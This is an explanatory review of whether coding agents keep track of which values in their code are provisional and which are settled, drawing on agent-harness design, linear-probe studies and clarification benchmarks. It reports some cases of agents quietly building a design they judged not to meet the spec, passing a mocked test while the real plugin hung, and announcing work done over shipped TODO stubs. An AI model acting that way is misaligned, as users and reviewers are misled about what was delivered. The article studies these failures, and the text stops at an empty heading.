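# Do coding agents track which values are provisional and which are settled?

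## Provisional and settled values in code written by agents

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop to complete a software task. It writes many concrete values, including constants, settings, sample data and functions that return a fixed answer. Some come from the user or from a measurement and should stay as they are. Others are there only so that the work can continue, such as a made-up password in a program that will not start without one.

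A *provisional value* is a constant, setting, data item or piece of code that its writer expects to replace or confirm before the work is final. A *settled value* is one that a requirement, a measurement or an explicit decision has fixed. A value's *status* is whether it is provisional or settled, and on what grounds. Human programmers also mix the two and sometimes forget which is which, but where an agent's record of status can be kept depends on how the agent system works.

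### How a coding agent works

The model runs inside a program called the *harness*, which executes the model's tool calls and controls what it sees in its context. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the working directory and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message or a request for a tool call, for instance to list the files in a folder. If it requests a call, the harness executes it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. This can go on for hundreds of calls before the model produces a final message, which ends the turn. Bolin points out that the main product is often the code the agent has left on the machine, rather than this message.

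Other agents use slight variations of this pattern. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source agents and found that seven rely mainly on this plain cycle. Every agent that let the model choose its own tools allowed it to read, search, edit and execute code.

Codex keeps its requests stateless, so the harness resends the whole history each time, including the model's earlier reasoning in encrypted form. A conclusion the model reached about a value at step 40 is therefore available at step 41 only if the history contains it or the model can derive it again from the history.

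The history must also fit in the *context window*, the maximum amount of text, input and output together, that a model can use in one call. According to Anthropic's *Best practices* for Claude Code, its coding agent, performance degrades as the window fills. Most harnesses shorten the history when it grows past some threshold. *Compaction* replaces the earlier history with a summary so that work can continue. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the summary in Claude Code keeps the user's requests and key code snippets but may lose detailed instructions from early on. Codex now uses a compaction item with encrypted contents, so a user cannot check whether it includes the reason for a number. Rombaut also found wide variation in how agents handle compaction. One minimal agent had no compaction and crashed when the window overflowed, while Google's Gemini CLI ran an extra model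 call after each summary to check for lost information.

Even less carries over between sessions. A new Claude Code session starts without the old conversation, but it loads a file of standing instructions that the user maintains and up to the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of notes that the agent saved earlier. Five of Rombaut's 13 agents kept nothing from one session to the next. An agent may also hand part of a job to a subagent, a helper with its own context window, and get back only a summary.

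A number that the agent writes into the code in the first minute is still there after compaction and in next week's session. The reason for the number is lost unless it was also recorded.

### Why the file does not settle the matter

An agent might write `timeout = 30` because a user required thirty seconds, or because thirty is a common timeout. The line looks the same either way, so whatever distinguishes the two cases has to be in the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text), its context, a comment, or a record outside the code.

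*AssumptionMiner* (2026) gives a formal definition of an implicit assumption that fits the guessed version. Let *p* be the prompt and *c* the code that a model produces from it. A proposition is an implicit assumption if it is not stated in *p*, *c* behaves as if it were true, and at least one alternative would also satisfy *p* but give meaningfully different code. "Meaningfully different" means different observable behaviour on at least one input that *p* does not exclude. The guessed timeout meets this definition because the user never mentioned a timeout, the program gives up after thirty seconds, and a sixty-second timeout would also have satisfied the request but given a different result when a server takes forty seconds to reply.

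A guess of this kind that its writer does not plan to revisit does not neatly fit the definition of either provisional or settled. But it has none of the grounds that would settle it, so it seems right to treat it as provisional until somebody confirms it.

Agents make such guesses partly because their instructions call for them. *SWE-Clar* (2026), which tests whether agents can clarify incomplete client requirements, includes a typical coding prompt that tells the agent to "choose a reasonable implementation" for unspecified details and to identify anything unfinished before delivery. Neither instruction requires the agent to report a guessed timeout, since the code around it is finished. In *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026) quote a practitioner they interviewed, who said the agent is "making a decision even if I don't". They add that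 once the code exists, it is hard to tell which assumptions came from the developer.

Later tests and reviews often fail to expose the guesses. Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, checked this on 40 programming tasks, each with one deliberately open point and two reference programs that differed only on that point. Three models wrote 600 test suites, and 42.7% of the suites contained no test that told the two programs apart. When a model reviewed the specification, tests and code together, it named the open point in 4 of 30 reviews. Pointing the reviewer at the requirement alone raised that to 30 of 30, but the reviews listed a median of seven points each, most of them about something else. Running the model again doesn't help much either. Mitsui cites work by Richter and Papadakis in which models settled on one reading of a vague requirement and kept it across repeated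 samples, so getting the same value every time is poor evidence that anyone asked for it.

The models in Mitsui's study generated code from short requirements rather than working inside a large repository, and an open point in a requirement is a broader category than a provisional value. Still, unstated choices are harder to spot in a repository, so the figures may well make agents look better than they are.

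### A worked example: currency conversion in a shop

Suppose a user asks an agent to add currency conversion to an online shop that prices its goods in euros, and mentions that the shop charges 20% tax. Halfway through the session the agent has written these lines:

```python
# shop/currency.py
TAX_RATE = 0.20
RATE_TIMEOUT = 30
EUR_TO_USD = 1.10
RATE_API_KEY = "abc123"
FORCE_CURRENCY = "USD"

# tests/test_currency.py
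ORDER = {"id": 1, "total_eur": 100.00}
```

The API key is a password-like string that identifies the shop to an outside exchange-rate service. The timeout is how many seconds the shop waits for that service to respond.

| Value | Where it came from | Status | What should happen before delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rate, 0.20 | The user stated it | Settled | Leave it alone |
| Timeout, 30 | The agent guessed | Provisional | Confirm it with the user or measure the service; failing that, report it as a guess |
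| Exchange rate, 1.10 | A stand-in, from before the agent had connected the rate service | Provisional | Replace it with a live lookup |
| API key, "abc123" | A dummy, because the program needs some key to start | Provisional | Read the key from a private setting and tell the user to supply one |
| Order of 100 euros | Sample data for a test | Settled, within the test | Keep it in the tests and out of the shop's own data |
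| Forced currency, USD | A debugging override, to see how dollar prices look | Provisional | Delete it |

The sample order and the dummy key are both made up, but only the order stays, because a test needs a known input. The timeout looks realistic, but nobody has approved it. So neither an agent nor a reviewer can tell which of these values are provisional by how fake they look.

They also fail in different ways if they ship. The rate service will reject the dummy key on the first request, and someone will notice. The override shows dollars to every customer, which is also hard to miss. The exchange rate is harder to catch because the shop keeps running while each sale is off by however far the market has moved from 1.10.

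Provisional values can also spread. Suppose the agent writes a test that converts the sample order and expects 110 dollars. The test now depends on the stand-in rate. When a later session connects the live rates, the test breaks, and an agent with no record of where 1.10 came from might put it back to fix the failure. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) offers some evidence on how errors accumulate like this. It tested agents on chains of twenty requests from real repository histories. Agents that could complete most of the requests individually completed only about half of the chains. The paper attributes this to poor verification, since later work builds on mistakes the agent does not notice. That result concerns mistakes in general, but a forgotten placeholder would spread in the same way.

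### Placeholders, stubs, fixtures, mocks and admitted debt

Programmers have names for most of the things in the table. A *placeholder* stands in for a real value that is not yet known or available, like the exchange rate and the key. A *stub* is a function with a name and signature but little or no working body, like a `convert()` that just returns its input. A *fixture* is fixed data for a test, like the sample order. A *mock* is an object that replaces a real component during a test and returns preset responses, like a pretend rate service that always returns 1.10.

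These names do not give the status away. Meszaros (2007), in *Test Double Patterns*, a standard catalogue of such stand-ins, has to separate two things that people call a "test stub". The ordinary sort replaces a component so that a test can control what the program receives, and it can stay in the test suite for good. The "Temporary Test Stub" is an empty shell with hard-coded return values, and the real component replaces it as soon as one exists. The two may be identical line for line. (Meszaros also uses "mock" more narrowly, for stand-ins that check which calls the program makes.)

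A mock can mislead even when it is used appropriately. Meszaros recommends running at least one test without the stand-in, because otherwise the tests exercise a different configuration from the one users will get. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) records a case in which a rebuilt plugin passed its start-up test in 19 milliseconds with a mock client, but still hung when the user retried it for real immediately afterwards.

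*Self-admitted technical debt* is a shortcut that a programmer acknowledges in writing, typically in a comment that begins with TODO or FIXME. *A Survey of Self-Admitted Technical Debt* (Sierra, Shihab and Kamei, 2019) traces the idea to Ward Cunningham, who in 1992 compared "not-quite-right code" to a debt because it brings a benefit now but requires more work later. In 2014 Potdar and Shihab extracted 101,762 comments from four large open-source systems, read them by hand and listed 62 patterns that signal such debt, including "hack", "fixme" and "hope everything will work". They found such comments in up to 31% of a system's files and coined the term "self-admitted technical debt".

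Despite the "self" in "self-admitted technical debt", their paper never required the person admitting the debt to have written the code, as *Who (Self) Admits Technical Debt?* (2020) points out. A TODO next to an agent's function may therefore be a human's remark about it. Admitted debt also overlaps only partly with provisional values. A guessed timeout with no comment is provisional, but nobody has admitted that it is. A comment complaining that a method is too complex admits a debt, though the method may be there to stay. *An Empirical Study On the Removal of Self-Admitted Technical Debt*, by Maldonado, Abdalkareem and colleagues, mentions cases in which admitted debt stayed for more than ten years.

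### Three senses of tracking

An agent *represents* status if the model's activations differ according to whether a value is provisional or settled. Researchers can test for this with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained to read a property from the activations. An agent *marks* status if it records the difference where others can find it, such as in a comment, a name like `PLACEHOLDER_RATE`, or its closing report. It *acts* on status if it treats the values differently before calling the work finished. In the shop example, the agent would replace the exchange rate and delete the override but leave the tax rate alone, because an agent that reopens every value is not distinguishing provisional values from settled ones.

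Each of these can happen without the others. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, describe a real case close to representing alone. An agent running the model DeepSeek V4 Flash had to write a method that repairs the failed fields of a record "while preserving structured fields", meaning without changing the good ones. It first considered a design that did this, then switched to one that could overwrite good fields. In its reasoning, it called the new design "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable", and it built that version. The code failed two of 69 tests. In another run, before the agent wrote any code, the harness told it that the task's maintainers might revise the description and wanted its advice. This time the agent reported the choice and called it "a judgment call".

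This evidence comes from written reasoning rather than activations, and the choice concerned a design rather than a constant. Still, the model clearly had access to the doubt, but it reported it only when its role changed. Wang and Zhang's explanation is that an agent working as a developer has already accepted the choice and so has nothing to report. When they dropped the advisor's role and asked a different model, GPT-5.6-Luna, the same thing directly, its pass rate on 113 tasks fell from 49.6% to 43.4%, no better than without any questions. The gap was seven tasks in one run, so it is suggestive at best.

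An agent can mark a value as provisional without acting on it, as in the familiar case of a TODO that ships. The agent writes `EUR_TO_USD = 1.10  # TODO: use live rate`, finishes the rest and announces that currency conversion works. In *TODO*, a study of code comments that mention AI tools, Al Mujahid and Imran (2026) found a function labelled as Gemini's work that only printed "TODO implement me". An agent can also mark a value without representing it as provisional. If it puts "adjust as needed" beside every constant out of habit, including the user's tax rate, the comment doesn't indicate which values are provisional.

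An agent can act on a provisional value without marking it. For example, it might leave the stand-in rate of 1.10 uncommented and replace it with the live lookup an hour later without saying so. The user would get a correct shop. But if the session had ended after half an hour, an agent in the next session would have found 1.10 in the code with no sign that it was a stand-in.

An agent can even replace a provisional value without representing it as provisional. Many teams run a scanner that rejects any change containing something that looks like a password. If the scanner blocks "abc123" and the agent moves the key into a private setting, the agent has removed the dummy because a check failed, whether or not the model internally distinguished it from the tax rate. Someone who saw only the final code could not tell whether the agent had kept track of which values were provisional.

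## Evidence from inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's weights can study its activations as well as the code it writes. So far they have mostly looked for signs that the code is correct, which is different from whether the values in it are settled. But a study of whether models track provisional values would use the same methods and run into the same problems.

### How a linear probe works

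A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a *hidden state*, a list of a few thousand numbers. A linear probe tests whether a weighted sum of those numbers can predict some property.

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) set out to predict, before Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, had written any code, whether it would solve a programming problem.

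1. **Label some examples.** Di Cicco gave the model 444 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems with tests, and recorded whether its first program passed. About 40% did.
2. **Save the hidden states.** For each problem, Di Cicco kept the 2,560 numbers at the last token of the prompt.
3. **Fit the probe.** It computes p = sigmoid(w·h + b). Here *h* is the hidden state and *w* is a list of weights of the same length. The product w·h multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and *b* shifts the total. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any total *z* into a number between 0 and 1, so a total of 0 gives 0.5 and a total of 2 gives 0.88. Fitting means choosing *w* and *b* so that *p* comes out high for the passes and low for the failures. The language model itself does not change.
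4. **Test it on problems it has not seen.** With so many weights and so few examples, a probe could simply memorise its training set.

Di Cicco also rescaled and compressed the hidden states before fitting the probe, which reached an AUC of 0.881. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen pass scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A high score does not show what the probe is detecting. Prompt length alone predicted success with an AUC of 0.657, perhaps because harder problems take longer to describe. Di Cicco therefore subtracted the part of each of the 2,560 numbers that length could linearly predict, then fitted the probe again. It still reached 0.842, so length explains little of the result. But Di Cicco did not control for difficulty, which ranged from easy to hard, so the probe may mostly be detecting hard problems.

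Even a probe that reads exactly the intended property shows only that the hidden state contains the information. The later layers may never use it, just as a mechanic can hear how fast an engine is turning from its hum, although the hum plays no part in running the engine.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *From Brewing into Resolution*. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B short Python programs whose answer was a single digit, and tried to read the answer from the hidden state at each layer with a linear probe. They also copied each hidden state into a new prompt that contained the question but not the program, and let the model's remaining layers produce an answer. On average, the model could first use the answer 10.7 layers after the probe could first read it, more than a third of the model's depth.

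The later layers could not always use an answer that the probe had found. When Chen and colleagues increased the depth of function calls from one to three, the probe found the answer at about the same layer, but the share of programs where the later layers could use it fell from about 79% to 40%. In some of the failed cases, they took the early hidden state that the probe could read and inserted it near the end of the model. The model then gave the right answer 22% to 38% of the time, depending on the type of program, so the information had been present but the model had not used it.

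### Signals of correct code

Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, looked for a signal of correctness in a model's hidden states for finished code. They paired each task's reference solution with a language model's failed attempt, recorded the hidden state at the last token of each, and subtracted one hidden state from the other. They used the direction in which these differences varied most as the correctness direction. They scored a new program by taking the dot product of its hidden state with that direction, which is a probe's w·h without the sigmoid.

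They tested Mistral, Qwen2.5-Coder, OpenCoder and CodeLlama, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks came from HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and BigCodeBench, whose tasks call external libraries. For each task, a method had to pick the one correct program out of four, so guessing would score about 25%. The ranges below run from the worst model to the best.

| Method of choosing | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
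|---|---|---|
| Program the model finds most probable | 4.8–6.4% | 21.3–36.8% |
| Model's stated confidence (better of two question formats) | 24.7–41.1% | 7.0–40.6% |
| Correctness direction, fitted on the same benchmark | 50.3–56.3% | 41.4–60.7% |

The direction might partly be detecting who wrote the code, because the correct program was always the benchmark's reference solution and the three wrong ones always came from language models. That would help explain why picking the most probable program did so badly on BigCodeBench. Authorship can't be the whole explanation, because the direction also helped to rank a model's own attempts. On BigCodeBench, choosing among several samples by this direction gave a 51.1% relative improvement over the model's direct answer, while choosing at random gave 32.5%.

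Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, tried to remove such incidental differences. They put one small fault in each correct program, such as changing `==` to `!=` or the constant 5 to 6, and kept the altered programs that failed their tests. A direction fitted on these pairs separated correct from faulty programs in new pairs of the same kind with 83.3% accuracy on BigCodeBench and 71.6% on HumanEval.

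The seeded-fault direction did much worse on the original task of picking one program out of four. On BigCodeBench it scored 19.6%, which is below chance, while a direction fitted on ordinary failed attempts scored 56.7%. On HumanEval the gap was smaller, with scores of 47.6% and 52.8% respectively. Part of the BigCodeBench loss came from reading the wrong layer, but even at the best layer the seeded-fault direction trailed by almost 25 points. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that telling a program from a damaged copy of itself is different from judging an independent attempt. They add that their artificial faults may not resemble the mistakes models actually make.

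They also compared 576 combinations of model, data, prompt and method. On both benchmarks, subtracting the average hidden state of incorrect programs from that of correct ones gave a better direction than the 2025 method. No other preference held on both, and the other choices that worked best on one benchmark often did poorly on the other. The "correctness direction" that researchers find therefore depends a lot on which examples they contrast.

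Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, studied newer and mostly larger models: Qwen3-Coder, GPT-OSS-20B, Nemotron-3-Nano and Olmo 3.1 32B. The paper uses "uncertainty" to mean the predicted chance that a program will pass its tests, so the target is still correctness. The probes were small neural networks and sets of decision trees rather than linear ones. The best probe for each model, using a single token's hidden state, reached an AUC of roughly 0.85 to 0.90 on LiveCodeBench, but only 0.64 to 0.74 on BigCodeBench tasks with short instructions. Probes trained on LiveCodeBench scored 0.58 to 0.65 on those BigCodeBench tasks.

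Klassert also checked calibration, meaning whether programs with a predicted 80% chance of passing pass about 80% of the time. On the skill score used, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average pass rate. For Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench, the probe scored 0.59, against 0.47 for the best method that adjusts a model's confidence afterwards. On the short-instruction BigCodeBench tasks, each model's best single-token score was only 0.04 to 0.11. Those tasks leave more to the programmer's assumptions, and a coding agent is most likely to guess a value on tasks like these.

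One of Klassert's experiments comes closer to examining single values. For each program known to be wrong, a probe ranked the lines by risk, and in the best setting the top three lines included a faulty one 81% of the time. But the labels marked 17% of lines in these programs as faulty for one model and 42% for the other, so three lines picked at random would often include a faulty one too.

### Correct, uncertain and provisional

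All of these studies except Chen and colleagues', which checked answers by running the programs, used tests to decide what counts as correct. In the shop example, code with the stand-in rate of 1.10 passes the test that expects 110 dollars, so a study that used tests would label it correct.

Correctness is whether a value meets the requirement. Uncertainty is how unsure the model is, or should be, that it does. Neither settles whether the value is provisional, and any of the three can occur without the others:

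- Suppose the agent writes an imitation of the rate service's response as a test fixture, to use until someone records a real one. The fixture is correct for its test and still provisional.
- If the user says the tax rate is 20% when the law says 19%, then 0.20 is wrong but settled. The agent might reasonably query it, but should not quietly replace it.
- The dummy key "abc123" is provisional, but there is hardly any uncertainty about it. The service will reject it.
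- The guessed timeout of 30 seconds is provisional but may well be right.

A correctness probe would probably miss the fixture and might flag the tax rate, the opposite of what a user would want from a check on provisional values. An uncertainty probe looks more useful for the timeout, since several values would have been plausible. But 30 is such a common timeout that a model could produce it with high confidence without any basis for it.

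### Tracking a fact that changes

A value's status can also change while the code stays the same. If the user reads the agent's plan and replies that a 30-second timeout is fine, the timeout becomes settled. To track the change, the agent has to combine the line of code with the user's later reply.

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, studied this kind of tracking with file locks. Their agent works in a small simulated file system with three log files and a report. It has to move every unlocked log file to an archive, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end. The opening message lists which files are locked. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips the lock on a random file and announces which file it changed, but not whether that file is now locked. The whole history stays in the prompt, so the agent can always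 work out the current state. Mouseli and Moayedi tested two open models, Qwen3-8B for 500 episodes per condition and Qwen3.5-9B for 300.

#### Removing the reasoning

When the models had to give a command without reasoning first, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempted moves and deletions targeted locked files, as did 15.2% of Qwen3.5-9B's. With reasoning, the rates were 1.4–2.3% and 3.4–4.8%. Access to earlier reasoning mattered much less. When Qwen3-8B reasoned at each step but couldn't see any of its previous reasoning, its rate was 1.9%, compared with 1.4% when it could see all of it. In episodes twice as long, however, keeping the earlier reasoning lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

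Earlier notes also helped a model that was not reasoning, as long as they were still true. Mouseli and Moayedi took 75 cases in which a note correctly said that a file was unlocked, then announced that its lock had flipped. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B still moved the file in 31 cases, slightly fewer than the 36 when nothing had changed. With the notes removed, it moved the file in only 10. When the model reasoned, it responded to the change, but it still moved the newly locked file in 21 of the 75 cases. In all 21, the lock had also flipped earlier in the episode, and the model seemed to confuse the two events. In a rerun, labelling each announcement with its place in the sequence cut the errors from 26 to 13.

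#### Replacing the reasoning

The benefit came from the content of the reasoning. On 400 saved histories, Qwen3-8B without reasoning broke the rule in 49% of its attempts to move or delete a file. Replacing the reasoning with an equal length of dots didn't clearly change that rate, while the model's own reasoning reduced it to 6%.

Placing an accurate table of every file's lock and location just before the command reduced the error rate only to 32%. The model often moved files that the table listed as locked. This seems important for coding agents because a list of provisional values is a similar table. Having the right status in the context may not be enough unless the agent also works out what to do about it.

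Mouseli and Moayedi then made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file started out locked, and swapped the reasoning between them. Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs when given the reasoning written for the unlocked version, and in none when given the original reasoning. The swapped text almost completely overrode the history. However, when they changed only the explicit statements about the lock, the choice to move the file changed in just one pair. The models apparently followed the plan in the reasoning more than the individual facts.

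In pairs where the lock had also flipped since the start, the swap still redirected Qwen3-8B, which moved the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, compared with 4 without the swap. The swap had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B.

#### Reading out the state

The last set of experiments tested whether the state is readable when the model does not reason. Mouseli and Moayedi asked the model whether a given file was locked and compared the probabilities of the two answers. When the lock had not changed since its state last appeared in the history, Qwen3-8B's answers had an AUC of 0.99. After an odd number of flips, the written value was out of date and the AUC fell to 0.28, far enough below 0.5 to show that the answers favored the outdated value. With reasoning, the AUC rose to 0.77. Qwen3.5-9B's AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.56, close to guessing, and reasoning did not help.

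Linear probes had a similar problem. On Qwen3-8B, their average AUC was around 0.9 for current values and between 0.54 and 0.61 for outdated ones. Over all cases, they were about as accurate as a classifier given only the words of the transcript (79% against 77%, weighting both classes equally), so they may have added little to what the text already showed.

To find out what the model was using, Mouseli and Moayedi turned to *activation patching*. They ran the model on the unlocked version of a history, copied in activations from the locked version, and measured how far the output *x* moved:

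R = (x_patched − x_unlocked) / (x_locked − x_unlocked)

An R of 1 means the patch reproduced the whole difference between the two versions, and an R of 0 means it had no effect. One probe classified the lock state almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99. But patching only along that probe's direction gave an R of at most 0.02, even for the model's own answer about the lock. Patching along the average difference between paired histories reproduced nearly the whole difference, although that direction classified the lock state slightly less accurately.

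That better direction still had almost no effect on whether the model moved the file. The model's answer about the lock and its decision to act depended on different parts of the prompt. A coding agent might likewise answer correctly that a value is a placeholder and then finish the task as if the value were settled.

Both models are small, come from one developer and worked on a toy task. A lock is also an explicit fact, while the status of a value is often only implied. Notes may matter more in real coding sessions, because compaction removes history that these agents always had.

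### What a probe for provisional status would need

None of these six studies tests whether a model represents a value as provisional, but their results suggest how to design a study that would.

Its basic material would be the same line of code under different status. The researcher would record the hidden state at the end of `RATE_TIMEOUT = 30` in sessions that differ only in where the 30 came from. The label should depend on those grounds rather than on anything the model says about its intentions. A few variants would rule out the most obvious shortcuts:

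| What the session contains | Status of the 30 | Shortcut it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for 30 seconds | Settled | (comparison case) |
| The user says to use 30 for now and promises the real limit later | Provisional | Detecting only that the user mentioned 30 |
| Nobody mentions a timeout and the agent picks 30 | Provisional | Detecting only phrases like "for now" |
| The agent picks 30 and the user later approves it | Settled | Remembering only the first status |
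| The user asks for 30, which is too short for the service | Settled | Detecting only that the value is wrong |

The study would also need some provisional values that happen to be right, so that a correctness probe would do no better than chance. A classifier that sees only the transcript should be the baseline, as in Mouseli and Moayedi's work, because words like "placeholder" make the task easy even without access to the model. The study also needs to handle session length the way Di Cicco handled prompt length.

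Held-out wordings matter just as much. If the training sessions use "for now" and "placeholder", the test sessions should use "until finance confirms" or no such phrase at all. Whole types of value should also be held out, so that a probe trained on timeouts is tested on keys and exchange rates. Ribeiro and colleagues' seeded faults show how a probe can do well on new pairs built the same way and fail on ordinary programs, so the final test should use real agent sessions. Cases where the status changes partway need a separate score, because most values never change and a probe that always reports the original status could otherwise look accurate.

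The last requirement is an intervention that changes behavior. The researcher would take a session in which the timeout of 30 is settled, patch in activations along the probe's direction from the matching session in which it is provisional, and let the agent finish. If the model uses that direction, the agent should become more likely to revisit the timeout or mention it in its report. The researcher would repeat the patch with random directions and a correctness direction as controls. Asking the agent whether the value is provisional would be a poor substitute, because its answers and actions can depend on different information.

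The patch should also leave the other values unchanged, which may be the hardest part. Mouseli and Moayedi tried to change Qwen3-8B's answer about one file by adding a probe direction to its activations, but none of their 36 settings changed that answer without also shifting the answers about other files.

A negative result from such a probe would be hard to interpret, because the model might store status in a form that no weighted sum can recover, or work it out only when it reasons about finishing the task. If the probe could detect status but the patch changed nothing, the model would be failing to act on the information. The probe could still be useful, because a harness could run it over each new line and list the likely provisional values before delivery. That requires access to the activations, which only the developers have for the strongest coding models.

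## Experiments with assumptions, notes and instructions that go out of date

In the shop example, the timeout was a guess that nobody confirmed, while the 20% tax rate was settled. But if the government raises the tax to 21% next year, 0.20 will be wrong, and an agent working from old notes will keep using it. The agent has to remember that the timeout was never confirmed, and it also has to notice if the tax rate has changed since it was confirmed.

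An agent could be good at one of these and bad at the other, so it matters which one an experiment tests. The experiments mostly use requirements, rules and everyday facts instead of constants in code, so applying their results to provisional values takes some extrapolation.

### Guesses that the user later rules out

*Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle guesses about what a user wants. Each short conversation included a request with several plausible readings and a message from the user that settled which one was right. The model then had to write an answer that fit the clarified request and kept nothing from the rejected reading. In the coding tasks, the request left open, for example, what a function should return, how to store the data or what to do in an unusual case. The main set contained 290 writing, planning and coding tasks. The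 models were Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are well behind today's best.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash both succeeded less often when the clarification came after the ambiguous request than when it came before, although they had the same information by the end. Pro's success rate fell from 50.0% to 42.8% of tasks, and Flash's fell from 55.4% to 45.7%. Forgetting probably doesn't explain much of this, because the clarifications were short and explicit, and Pro satisfied the stated constraints equally often in both orders (about 74%).

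A judge model also scored how much of the rejected reading remained in each answer, where 0 meant none. When the ambiguous request came first, the average was 0.256 for coding and 0.125 for writing. 24.4% of the coding answers succeeded, compared with 69.3% of the writing answers. Lin and colleagues suggest that a writer can fix a wrong guess by changing a few sentences, while in code the guess shapes the functions and data formats that the rest of the code depends on.

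In the shop, for example, the agent might assume that dollars are the only foreign currency and build a `to_usd()` function and a `total_usd` column. If the user then mentions that Swiss customers will pay in francs, the agent may well add a francs option but leave the column and every report that reads from it unchanged.

The models also acknowledged corrections in 93.5% of coding trials but changed their behavior in only 86.4%. In writing trials, they acknowledged corrections in 84.0% and changed their behavior in 94.3%. So users should still check the code when a coding agent says it has understood a correction.

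In a small follow-up, Lin and colleagues told the model to discard its earlier assumptions and rebuild the answer from the clarified requirement. Success rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and the judge found nothing left over from the earlier assumptions. This suggests the models normally patch their first idea instead of starting again. But the judge was itself Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the paper does not rule out that the models are simply sensitive to where a message appears in the prompt.

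The work builds on *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, by Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025). According to Lin and colleagues, that paper found that strong models often make assumptions early in a long conversation and fail to recover after a mistake. The newer experiments show that some of the problem remains even when the user corrects the mistake directly.

### Asking or filling in

An agent can avoid these problems by asking before it builds on a guess. In one of Lin and colleagues' experiments, when the prompt didn't tell the models to ask, they asked a clarifying question in only 15% of trials and committed to a wrong reading in 42.5%. When the prompt did tell them to ask, they always asked and never committed to a wrong reading.

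*SWE-Clar* gives its agents that instruction, so it measures how well they ask questions, not whether they would ask unprompted. Its 100 tasks come from jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and can question a simulated client, who knows the full requirements, for any number of rounds before building the software without further contact.

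The agents stopped asking questions early. When they ended the conversation, they had fully drawn out an average of only 33.6% to 53.7% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. They could work out some of the others from the files supplied with the job, and they had to guess the rest. For two models, the benchmark also compared three levels of information, scoring each by how often the finished software passed every test.

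| What the agent had to work with | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The incomplete request and the files | 6% | 5% |
| The same, plus answers to its own questions | 49% | 39% |
| Complete requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

Even without any contact, the software met more than a third of the individual requirements. This figure overstates how well filling in works, because a project has several requirements and almost always fails at least one. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models in the main comparison, passed 67% of the tasks when it asked its own questions.

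When the two models in the table could ask more questions while they coded, their scores fell to 26% and 13%. *SWE-Clar* tentatively attributes the lower scores to agents confusing assumptions they have since dropped with the current requirements, which would fit what Lin and colleagues saw in their coding tasks. The agents may also have started coding with too few answers because they knew they could ask later.

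Agents sometimes wrote code that failed requirements they could describe correctly. To test what the agent knows, the benchmark starts a separate run from the same conversation and asks it questions about the requirements. Depending on the model, the agent answered correctly but wrote failing code for 6.1% to 7.8% of all requirements. In one case, GPT-5.6 Luna explained that malformed historical data should cause an error while an empty history should not, but its code converted an invalid empty input into a valid empty list and reported nothing.

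The details that an agent makes up here are provisional from the start, but neither score depends on whether it tells the client that it made them up.

### What compaction removes

In a long session, the agent also has to carry its assumptions through compaction. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, compared five ways of doing this within one open-source harness, OpenCode:

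- The model summarizes its own work, which is the default in most harnesses.
- The harness also clears out old tool outputs.
- The harness saves the full history to a file before the summary, so that the agent can look things up.
- The harness deletes the model's older reasoning before the summary.
- A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, writes the summary.

They ran these on three benchmarks with long tasks. In PaperBench, the agent reproduces a machine-learning paper. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds a program that it can run but whose source code it cannot see. In PostTrainBench, it improves a small language model with further training. The paper covers four models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rarely filled enough of its context to trigger compaction, so the useful evidence comes from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the older GPT-5.3-Codex.

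None of the alternatives clearly beat the default. Starting compaction at 160,000 tokens rather than 380,000 also made no measurable difference for Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lower threshold.

The exceptions were mostly on PaperBench. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 there when compaction began at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 when it began at 260,000 or later. Haiku's summaries lowered its score further, to 0.18. GPT-5.4 fell from 0.59 to 0.43 with Haiku's summaries, and by the same amount when the harness deleted its older reasoning. That last result is relevant here because an agent often records its doubts about a value only in its reasoning. But the PaperBench results come from three papers with two runs per setting, and deleting the reasoning did not lower the other two models' scores.

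Salle and colleagues say there was no effect because the goal never changes in these benchmarks and the agent's work stays on disk. After a compaction, the agent can read its own files and carry on.

#### Rules and instructions

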